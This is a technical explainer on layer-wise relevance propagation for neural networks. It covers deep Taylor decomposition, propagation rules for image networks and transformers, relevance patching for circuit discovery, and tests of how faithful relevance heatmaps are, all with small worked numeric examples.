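Bach and colleagues chose their rules because they conserve relevance and work well in practice. Montavon, Bach and colleagues later derived the α1β0 rule from a standard tool of calculus, the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its value and slopes at a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (slope for x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

If f(x̃) is zero, x̃ is called a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the output among the features. For a photograph that a network recognizes as a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred. But a search for a root point of a deep network can easily find an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original and so explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by making a separate, much simpler expansion for each unit.

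The derivation makes three assumptions about a ReLU unit k:

1. Its relevance is its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k·c_k, and this factor is positive and stays constant when the activations below change.
2. Its bias is zero or negative.
3. The right root point is the one reached by shrinking all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction t, and leaving the other inputs alone, until the unit's weighted sum is zero.

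By the first assumption, the relevance of unit k behaves like a ReLU unit with weights c_k·w_jk. The second ensures that the root point exists, because once the positive contributions have gone, the weighted sum can't be above zero. At the root point, inputs with positive weights have changed by t·a_j and the others have not changed at all. The expansion therefore gives

R_{j←k} = t · c_k · a_j·w⁺_jk

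The relevance is zero at the root point and grows in a straight line from there, so these shares add up to exactly R_k. This means that t·c_k must equal R_k / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk. Substituting it gives the α1β0 rule:

R_{j←k} = (a_j·w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk) · R_k

In the small network, the factor for the hidden units is exactly 0.5. For h1, only x1 has a positive weight, so the search goes from (3, 2) to the root point (2, 2). The relevance of x1 is 0.5 · (3 − 2) = 0.5, and that of x2 is zero. For h3, both inputs shrink together to (0, 0), so x1 receives 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 and x2 receives 0.5 · 2 = 1. The totals for x1 and x2 are again 2 and 1.

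Other root points lead to other rules. If all inputs shrink by the same fraction, the root point of h1 is also (0, 0), and the relevances are 1.5 and −1, as under the 0-rule. Samek, Arras and colleagues object that such a distant reference point causes spurious negative relevance. The γ-rule lies between α1β0 and the 0-rule, because inputs with positive weights shrink 1 + γ times as fast as the others. Choosing a rule therefore also means choosing what to compare the input with. For h1 at (3, 2), α1β0 uses an input in which x1 is no larger than x2, and the 0-rule uses (0, 0).

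To continue to the next layer down, the derivation needs the first assumption to hold there too. The new factor is

c_j = Σ_k w⁺_jk · (a_k / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk) · c_k

The factor is positive, but it depends on the activations. Montavon and colleagues consider it approximately constant because each activation affects it only through two nested sums, but critics of the derivation dispute this step. In the small network, the factor for x1 is 0.67 at (3, 2) and 0.75 at (4, 2). This change doesn't matter here because there is no layer below, but in a deeper network the next expansion would leave it out.

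Montavon, Bach and colleagues first tested deep Taylor decomposition on a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units, where the derivation is exact. The network had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The method conserved the output and gave no negative scores, as the theory requires. Using the nearest root point of the whole network lost much of the relevance, and sensitivity analysis assigned much of the relevance to the image's empty border.

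### Pixels, pooling layers and skip connections

The α1β0 rule assumes activations that are never negative. Pixel values often can be, because programs usually shift them so that zero is a mid-tone. If every pixel x_i must lie between a lowest value l_i and a highest value h_i, a root point within this range leads to a different rule for the first layer, the z^B-rule:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i q_ij) · R_j

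where q_ij stands for (x_i − l_i)·w⁺_ij + (x_i − h_i)·w⁻_ij.

Suppose the small network's inputs range from 0 to 4. At h1, x1 counts as 3 because it is 3 above its minimum, and x2 counts as 2 because it is 2 below its maximum. The 0.5 splits into 0.3 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, which brings their totals to 1.8 and 1.2. Now x2 gets credit because a higher value would have switched h1 off.

Real heatmaps can show this credit for absence. Montavon (2016) uses this rule in *Tutorial*, a programming guide to LRP, to explain a digit classifier's scores. The heatmap for a "3" highlights two bars of background next to the digit, where ink would probably have turned it into an "8".

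When inputs can take any value, the nearest root point gives the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In the small network the squared weights are all 1, so each input receives 1.5. In the test with two digits, the w²-rule and the z^B-rule both produced blurred heatmaps. The w²-rule's heatmaps did not line up perfectly with the digits, while the z^B-rule's covered the digits completely and lined up well.

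Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, also need a rule. Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the largest activation. Montavon and colleagues divided it in proportion to the activations, so that the relevance does not shift abruptly when a different activation becomes the largest. The programming guide similarly treats the layer as if it computed an average.

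A residual network such as ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. Otsuki and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to these networks by splitting relevance between the block and the skip connection while keeping the total unchanged. Normalization and attention layers raise harder problems, which matter most in language models.

### Four steps for each layer

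Most of these rules fit a single procedure. The programming guide replaces each weight w with ρ(w), where the function ρ (rho) depends on the rule. For the 0-rule and the ε-rule, ρ leaves the weight unchanged. For the γ-rule it is w + γ·w⁺, and for α1β0 it is w⁺. Each layer then takes four steps:

1. Forward: z_k = ε + Σ_j a_j·ρ(w_jk)
2. Divide: s_k = R_k / z_k
3. Backward: c_j = Σ_k ρ(w_jk)·s_k
4. Multiply: R_j = a_j·c_j

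In the lower layer of the small network, at (3, 2) and with α1β0, step 1 gives 3, 2 and 5 for the three hidden units, since only positive weights count. Dividing the units' relevances of 0.5, 0 and 2.5 by these numbers gives about 0.17, 0 and 0.5. In step 3, the sums are 0.17 + 0.5 = 0.67 for x1 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for x2. Multiplying these by the inputs gives relevances of 3 · 0.67 = 2 for x1 and 2 · 0.5 = 1 for x2.

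Step 1 is an ordinary forward pass through the layer with altered weights. Step 3 is the gradient of Σ_k z_k·s_k with respect to the activations, with s_k held constant. Standard neural network software already computes both, so convolutional layers need no separate code. The z^B-rule uses the same steps with two extra sets of weights and the pixel limits.

### Which rule suits which layer

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows why this works badly, using a photograph of a cat and a dog. When every layer of VGG-16 uses the 0-rule, the heatmaps are noisy and too complex to read. Using α1β0 throughout produces heatmaps that look clean, but those for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlight nearly the same places. This is because α1β0 discards negative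 weights, which help separate the two classes, for example by making a dog's features count against "tiger cat".

The usual solution is to apply different rules to different layers. Layers near the output need a rule that keeps negative contributions, so that the heatmap depends on the class. In layers closer to the input, a rule that favours positive contributions limits the noise. The table compares two such combinations for VGG-16.

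| Part of the network | Montavon's guide | Kohlbrenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | 0-rule | 0-rule, or ε-rule with a very small ε |
| Upper convolutional layers | ε-rule | αβ-rule |
| Lower convolutional layers | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | αβ-rule |
| First layer | z^B-rule | Flat rule or z^B-rule |

The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs. Using it in more of the lower layers makes the heatmap coarser, so that it highlights the general area of the cat instead of patches of fur. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes a similar mix of rules, with the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and the z^B-rule near the input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions using α1β0 in every hidden layer as an alternative for images. That rule has no settings to adjust, but it brings back the problem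 of similar heatmaps for different classes.

Researchers first adopted such combinations because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested them by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside the annotators' box around each object. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from another collection, and the combined rules located objects better than earlier versions of LRP. The test assumes that the networks rely on the object more than on its surroundings. The researchers checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with a uniform colour, and covering the object lowered the score more. The assumption may still fail for individual images, and an accurate heatmap of a network that relies on the background would then do poorly on the test.

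The difference also shows in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, which Samek and colleagues examined in 2020. Using the ε-rule in every layer produced heatmaps that were hard to interpret because positive and negative scores alternated so often. A combination of rules showed clearly that baldness counted as evidence for both the youngest group (0 to 2) and the oldest (over 60), and against the group from 25 to 32.

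Montavon and colleagues advise against designing networks with many fully connected layers, because these layers spread relevance over too many units. They also recommend keeping biases at zero or below during training, as the derivation requires, but this constraint can't be applied to a network that is already trained.

Users must also decide which number to divide. Several classes can have high scores at once. In a photograph with a passenger car and a locomotive, both vehicles contributed positively to the "passenger car" score. Samek and colleagues then explained log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "passenger car". The locomotive's relevance became negative, because evidence for "locomotive" lowers p. Both heatmaps can be right, since the first shows the evidence for a class and the second shows why that class beat its rivals.

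### Regions and single units

Because relevance scores add up to the output, or nearly so, the sum over a group of features can be read as that group's share of the output. Programs usually add up the scores of each pixel's three colour values before drawing a heatmap. Comparing the total score inside an object's bounding box with the total outside shows how much a network relies on the surroundings. When Samek, Montavon and colleagues did this for 20 classes of photograph, most of the relevance for "airplane" and "sheep" lay inside the box, while the surroundings mattered much more for "chair" and "sofa". Scores can also be summed over many examples. In a model that predicts the strength of concrete, Samek and colleagues grouped similar samples and compared the total relevance of the concrete's age with that of its ingredients.

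A heatmap can also be filtered to include only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit. In the small network at (3, 2), α1β0 assigns a total relevance of 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. Of the relevance of x1, 0.5 comes through h1 and 1.5 through h3, while all the relevance of x2 comes through h3. Filtering therefore separates the relevance due to the difference between the inputs, which passes through h1, from the relevance due to their sum, which passes through h3. The totals combine the two.

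Filtering through one unit is less informative if that unit is polysemantic. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) replaces single units with subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activations. The method learns subspaces that separate a prediction into distinct components, then draws a heatmap for each. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as "basketball", it split the usual LRP heatmap into several parts.

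## How is relevance propagated through a language model?

Relevance propagation can divide a language model's score for the next token among the tokens of the prompt, much as it divides an image classifier's class score among pixels. But the rules for image networks suit layers that add up activations with fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies activations by each other and rescales them by their overall size, and applying the older rules to these operations changes the total amount of relevance.

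### Attention, normalization and gates

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the activations at each position. To produce its output at position j, the head multiplies the query there by the key of every token i it can see. Each product, divided by a constant, is a score s_ij. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights p_ij, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

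p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_kj)
y_j = Σ_i p_ij·v_i

In a small example, two tokens each consist of a single number, 3 and 2, which serve as their own keys and values, and the query is 1. The scores are 3 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 2.73. Gradient × input gives 2.78 to the first token, 0.14 to the second and 0.20 to the query, which adds up to 3.12. This total is higher than the output because each token affects the output twice, through its value and through its weight. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the size of the error under a simplifying assumption. The error is twice the covariance between the scores and the values (a measure of how far tokens with higher scores also have higher values), multiplied by the gradient of the final output. In the example, it is 0.39.

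Normalization layers are a bigger problem for gradient × input. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, only divides by the root mean square. Doubling every input to such a layer leaves its outputs unchanged. The sum of gradient × input over all the inputs measures the effect of scaling them together, so it is zero. For the activations 3 and 2, RMSNorm divides by 2.55, so the first output is 1.18. Gradient × input assigns 0.36 of this output to the first activation and −0.36 to the second. In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Ali and colleagues show that a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance remains. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000.

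Gated layers have the opposite fault, because gradient × input counts their relevance twice. Their neurons compute a = SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g·σ(g) and σ(g) rises from 0 to 1 as g increases. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.72. If σ(g) stays fixed, gradient × input assigns 5.72 to g and another 5.72 to u, since removing either factor would remove the whole product. Arora and colleagues prove that this doubling happens each time a path crosses a gated layer, so a path through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times.

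### Holding weights and scales constant

Ali and colleagues repair attention and normalization by treating the troublesome quantities as constants while they compute the explanation. If the attention weights are constants, the head is an ordinary linear layer, and the 0-rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj) · R(y_j)

In the example the tokens now receive 2.19 and 0.54, which add up to the output of 2.73. The query receives nothing.

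For normalization, they treat the divisor as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, and this is linear too. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so each activation keeps the relevance of its own output. In the example, that is 1.18 for the first activation and 0 for the second. A programmer can implement all of this without special code by marking the attention weights and the divisors as constants and running gradient × input as usual. This takes no longer than ordinary gradient × input.

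Ali and colleagues tested the repairs by replacing a text with placeholder tokens and then restoring the real words, most relevant first. A better explanation makes the probability of the correct class rise faster. On one set of film reviews, the average probability over the whole process was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for gradient × input. Fixing only the attention weights raised it to 0.855, fixing only the normalization raised it to 0.907, and fixing both gave 0.908, so nearly all of the gain came from normalization. On a second set of reviews, fixing only the attention weights did slightly worse than plain gradient × input.

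They also used the method to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But the names "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the classifier most strongly towards "positive", while "chan" and "castro" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards "negative".

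The last two rules are the identity rule and the half rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers did not pass relevance through the activation functions of the MLP blocks. The identity rule does so by giving a function's input the same relevance as its output. For SiLU, this amounts to treating σ(g) as a constant. The half rule divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. In the example, the neuron's relevance is 5.72, so g and u each receive 2.86.

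### Relevance for the attention weights

Treating attention weights as constants has a cost, because the explanation can no longer show why a head attended to one token and not another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass relevance through the weights as well. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, set out the two rules this requires. The rule for products splits relevance equally between weights and values. For values that are single numbers, a weight receives

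R(p_ij) = p_ij·v_i·R(y_j) / (2·y_j)

and the value receives the same amount from position j. (A small ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The softmax rule passes the weights' relevance on to the scores:

R(s_i) = s_i · (R(p_i) − p_i·Σ_k R(p_k))

In the example, the weights receive 1.10 and 0.27, and so do the values. The softmax rule turns the weights' total of 1.37 into 0.29 for the first score and −0.20 for the second. Each score is the product of a key and the query, so the product rule applies again and halves these amounts.

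| Method | First token (3) | Second token (2) | Query | Total, for an output of 2.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 3.12 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.19 | 0.54 | 0 | 2.73 |
| AttnLRP's rules | 1.24 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.46 |

Almost half of the output is missing from the last row. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, treat the softmax the same way and acknowledge that this does not conserve relevance. They accept this because a softmax produces nonzero weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from any particular score, and dividing that part among the scores is unstable.

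The two approaches assign different relevance to tokens that only affect where a head attends. For example, a good model continues the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose a head copies "Mary" to the end of the prompt, and the second "John" matters only because it keeps this head from attending to the first "John". If the attention weights are treated as constants, the head passes all its relevance to "Mary" and none to the second "John". AttnLRP's rules can assign relevance to the second "John" through the query, but the scores then no longer add up to the output.

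Experiments have not settled which choice is better. Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and found them more faithful than the alternatives. But Lee and Millan Arias imitated AttnLRP on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 while passing relevance only through the product of weights and values, not through the softmax. Their version and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a test that removes image patches in order of relevance.

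Jantsch and colleagues make the division of relevance adjustable by giving the query, key and value paths shares that add up to 1, and doing the same for the two factors of a gated neuron. Giving the whole attention share to the value path would be equivalent to holding the attention weights constant. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blanking out the most important tokens, which should make the right answer less likely, and by keeping only those tokens, which should preserve it. The difference between the two results was 28.1 on factual sentences, 74.8 on reading comprehension and 30.2 on film reviews. The next best methods, all simple readings of the model's attention weights, reached 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. The comparison did not include AttnLRP.

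### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer also needs information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP never assigned relevance to this information. Their method treats each input as a token paired with its position.

Some models learn a vector P_i for each position and add it to the token's own vector, E_i. Relevance then divides in proportion, as it does for any sum:

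R(P_i) = P_i · R(P_i + E_i) / (P_i + E_i + ε)

Most current language models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the position. In every layer of these models, Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. They can do this only because AttnLRP propagates relevance to queries and keys, which would receive none if the attention weights were treated as constant.

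Their tests again remove or restore tokens in order of relevance and measure how far the model's output differs from the original. For LLaMa-2 7B, trained to classify film reviews, the error in one test was 7.63 with AttnLRP and 6.52 with the new method. For the much smaller Tiny-LLaMa, it fell 39 percent, from 8.07 to 4.92. (The paper's text gives 51 percent, but its table lists that improvement for a variant that uses only the relevance of positions.) The error fell by about 8 percent on multiple-choice questions for LLaMa-3 8B and by about 3 percent on predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles. Results for vision transformers were mixed. When the least relevant parts of an image were removed first, the new method beat AttnLRP for all three sizes of model, but when the most relevant parts were removed first, AttnLRP did better in half of the comparisons.

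Positions alone did about as well as AttnLRP in most of these tests. With rotary encoding, the position scores probably measure more than position, which would make this result less surprising. A rotation's score is a fixed share of the relevance of a query and a key, both of which also depend on what the token is. The score may therefore reflect how much a token took part in attention more than its position. The final map also keeps only positive contributions, so it does not conserve relevance even where the individual rules do.

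### A rule for every operation

Each new type of layer has so far required a new propagation rule and usually a modified copy of the model. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias presented in a December 2025 paper, avoids this by attaching a rule to each kind of elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, instead of each kind of layer. Deep learning software already records every such operation in a computation graph, which it uses to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP works backwards through this graph.

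The main difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. The gradient of c = a + b is 1 for both a and b, so the software does not keep their values. A relevance rule does need them. The simplest one that Lee and Millan Arias propose divides relevance by size:

R(a) = R(c) · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

If a = 3 and b = −2, a receives 60 percent of the relevance and b receives 40 percent. The 0-rule would give them 300 and −200 percent, large opposing amounts like those that hidden unit h1 produced in the small network. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored activation from which it can recompute the value. It then completes the postponed step. Skip connections can make two postponed parts of the graph depend on each other, in which case the program searches ahead out of order.

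DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which cover 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including image, speech and language models and Mamba, which does not use attention. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, whether or not the rule gives a good explanation. Lee and Millan Arias tested the explanations on four models. On the image network VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and the specialized library Zennit scored 1.69, although DynamicLRP was slower and used more memory. On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP but used more memory.

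In two question-answering models, the token with the highest relevance fell within the correct answer 93.7 and 95.1 percent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a model that has to find an answer in a passage probably relies on the answer's own words. The result is only weak evidence that the scores identify the clues that led the model to the answer.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, avoid separate rules differently, by applying integrated gradients to each attention or MLP block as a whole. They tried this on BERT-base, an older and fairly small language model, and the result depended strongly on their choice of baseline for attention.

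### From words to components

A heatmap over a prompt shows which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Relevance propagation passes through every layer on the way to the input, so it also produces a relevance score for every neuron, as described in the documentation of the AttnLRP software, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*. A user can also stop the propagation before it reaches the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this to rank the attention heads of a translation model.

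Researchers usually test whether a component matters by activation patching, which uses an original input and a "patch" input that differs from it in some important respect. They run the model on the original, replace one component's activation with its value on the patch input, and measure the change in the output. This tests the component's effect by intervening on the model, but it needs a separate run for every component.

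Attribution patching estimates all these changes together from two forward runs and one backward pass:

change ≈ (a_patch − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation and L is the output of interest. The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from a to a_patch. *RelP*, by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), introduces relevance patching (RelP). This method keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with c, the factor in R = a·c that LRP computes for each activation.

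The small network shows how the estimates can differ. At (3, 2), the gradients are 1 and 0, and the α1β0 rule gives factors of 0.67 and 0.5. The patch input is (1, 4), and we replace one input at a time. The last row shows a smaller replacement.

| Replacement | True change in output | Gradient estimate | Relevance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 3 to 1 | −1 | −2 | −1.33 |
| x2 from 2 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
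| x1 from 3 to 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

The gradient is exact for small changes but becomes inaccurate once one input overtakes the other. Relevance is more accurate for the large changes here and less accurate for the small one, so its advantage depends on how different the two inputs are.

### How well RelP predicts patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true patching on indirect object identification, a standard task. They used 100 pairs of prompts based on sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped in the patch version, and measured the difference between the scores for the two names. The table gives the correlation with true patching for five of the eight models, first for the gradient and then for RelP.

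| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimate was useless, while RelP was almost as good as patching itself. In GPT-2 Small, much of the error in the gradient estimate came from the first MLP block, which works almost like an extension of the token vectors. Because a correlation is sensitive to a few extreme values, one badly estimated block can greatly lower it.

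The gain was usually small for attention outputs. The correlation rose by no more than about 0.03 in five of the eight models and fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. One reason may be that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied no special rule to attention in these experiments, neither constant weights nor AttnLRP's rules. They used the 0-rule for linear layers, which by itself gives the same factors as the gradient, so the improvement must come from the rules for normalization, activation functions and gates.

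RelP was better than the gradient on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, but its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 would make it a poor substitute for patching. All eight models are small by current standards. The task also has a known patch input and a one-word answer, whereas free-form text often has no obvious patch input to compare with.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers set every component outside it to its average activation. If m is the output of interest, the circuit's faithfulness is

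(m with only the circuit active − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

The ideal value is 1. Researchers also compute the same fraction for everything outside the circuit, and this should be close to 0. Otherwise the model has other ways of producing the behaviour.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. About 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it, which seemed to confirm that neurons are a poor basis for circuits. RelP found these circuits about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, using much less computation.

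Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion after making two changes. First, they treated the activations inside an MLP block as its neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had usually used the numbers in the block's output. Each of these activations has passed through the nonlinear function separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, holding the attention weights constant, which eliminated the remaining difference in size. About 200 neurons then came close to the ideal values on both measures.

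The test used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to check it. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". The final check ran on the original model, so errors in the propagation rules could worsen the choice of neurons but could not inflate the score. Arora and colleagues obtained similar results in two Gemma 2 models. The approach also worked when they used an activation of zero, instead of patch sentences, as the point of comparison.

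RelP's advantage did not extend to sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream. On a benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of the best plain gradient method.

To see whether people can make sense of such circuits, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then strengthened, weakened or reversed each group. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's first choice of answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the capital-naming group made the model answer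 with the state instead of its capital.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest, but weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

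## Do relevance scores reflect what the network computed?

No one knows the correct relevance scores for a large network, so researchers test relevance methods indirectly. They remove the highest-scoring features to see how the output changes, randomize the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, or use tasks where they already know which parts of the input contain the evidence. LRP has done well on some of these tests and badly on others, and its results depend heavily on the propagation rule.

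### Removing the most relevant features

Pixel-flipping removes an input's features one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the scores. In the small network at (3, 2), the α1β0 rule gives x1 a relevance of 2 and x2 a relevance of 1. Removing x1 first, by setting it to zero, lowers the output from 3 to 2, and removing x2 then lowers it to 0. Removing x2 first would leave the output at 3 until x1 was also removed, so the rule ranks the two features correctly.

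The sizes of the scores are harder to judge. Removing x1, which has a relevance of 2, lowers the output by only 1, and removing x2, which has a relevance of 1, does not change it. Without x2, h3 falls from 5 to 3 but h1 rises from 1 to 3, and the two changes cancel. The α1β0 rule leaves out the effect on h1. The 0-rule gives x2 a score of 0, which matches the effect of removing it, but it gives x1 a score of 3, although removing x1 only lowers the output from 3 to 2.

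The arithmetic is correct under both rules. Removal measures how the output changes when one input is taken away and the other stays, while division splits the whole output between the inputs, including the part that either could have produced alone.

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores, so it rates 2 and 1 the same as 3 and 0. It does penalize α1β0 in the equivalent network with two hidden units, where x2 has the higher score, so the test removes it first. The test assumes that relevance should predict the effect of removing an input, not trace the network's steps.

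Removing part of a photograph also creates a picture unlike any the network was trained on. A black square may lower the "cat" score because it looks odd rather than because it hides the cat. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by replacing patches with blurred copies, which keep the colours but lose the texture. The test blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks. Several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation, an older method that sends the gradient backwards but discards its negative values at every ReLU, also beat them. Several of the researchers helped to develop LRP, and they acknowledge that altering the image differently would give different measurements.

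Another remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on images that lack their most relevant pixels. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on this test than a random choice of pixels. But if two regions carry the same information, the retrained network can learn to use the second when the first is missing, even if the original relied only on the first.

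The 2025 and 2026 comparisons on transformers are also mostly removal tests, and which method scores better can depend on which parts are removed first, as it did for AttnLRP and the method of Bakish and colleagues. The agreement between RelP and activation patching is stronger evidence because it covers the size of each effect as well as the ranking.

### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that keeps the image the same while replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. This changes the network's output, so a faithful heatmap should change too. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its heatmaps stayed the same when the last layer was randomized.

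Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP on 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The α1β0 rule also failed. They then kept the weights unchanged and computed the heatmap for a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. With α1β0, the two heatmaps had a structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) very close to 1. For methods that passed, SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

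Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed the problem in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the α1β0 rule in every layer except the first, and drew heatmaps for each network's three most likely classes and for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The heatmaps for any one photograph were almost identical.

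They blamed the ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which determine which units can receive relevance and do so in the same way for every class. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient passes through the same layers and still differs clearly between classes.

### Why positive shares lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found the cause in the propagation rule. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 percent to the second. The second unit passes 40 percent to the first and 60 percent to the second. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance at the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it at the second.

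| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Each layer mixes the two amounts, and no later layer separates them. The difference shrinks at each layer to three tenths of what it was, because 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

In general, a layer's shares form a matrix Z, and the relevance below the layer is Z times the relevance above it. Under α1β0 no entry of Z is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of layers grows:

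Z1·Z2·Z3·… → c·dᵀ

Here c and d are fixed lists of numbers, and dᵀ is d written as a row. Whatever relevance v enters at the top, the result is c·(dᵀv), which is c multiplied by a single number. The class can therefore change only the heatmap's overall strength, and programs usually rescale heatmaps before showing them. The heatmap still depends on the photograph, because the activations determine the shares.

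The theorem requires that the matrices converge to a limit in which every unit passes on some relevance and any two units share at least one recipient. It describes infinitely long chains of matrices, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly real networks approach this state. They propagated two random relevance vectors down from the same layer and computed the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Even in the small six-layer network, the median cosine for α1β0 exceeded 0.999999.

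Negative shares can prevent this. If the first unit passes on 150 and −50 percent of its relevance and the second −50 and 150 percent, the difference between the classes doubles at every layer. After five layers, the relevance for "cat" is 16.5 and −15.5. The scores still depend on the class and add up to 1, but they are now large and opposite in sign, which would look like noise on a heatmap.

### Which rules keep the class

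| Rule | Influence of the later layers on the heatmap |
|---|---|
| 0-rule | Kept, but the result is gradient × input, with its noise |
| α1β0 | Lost in all three networks |
| α2β1 | Largely lost, despite its negative shares |
| α5β4 | Partly kept in VGG-16, mostly lost in ResNet-50 |
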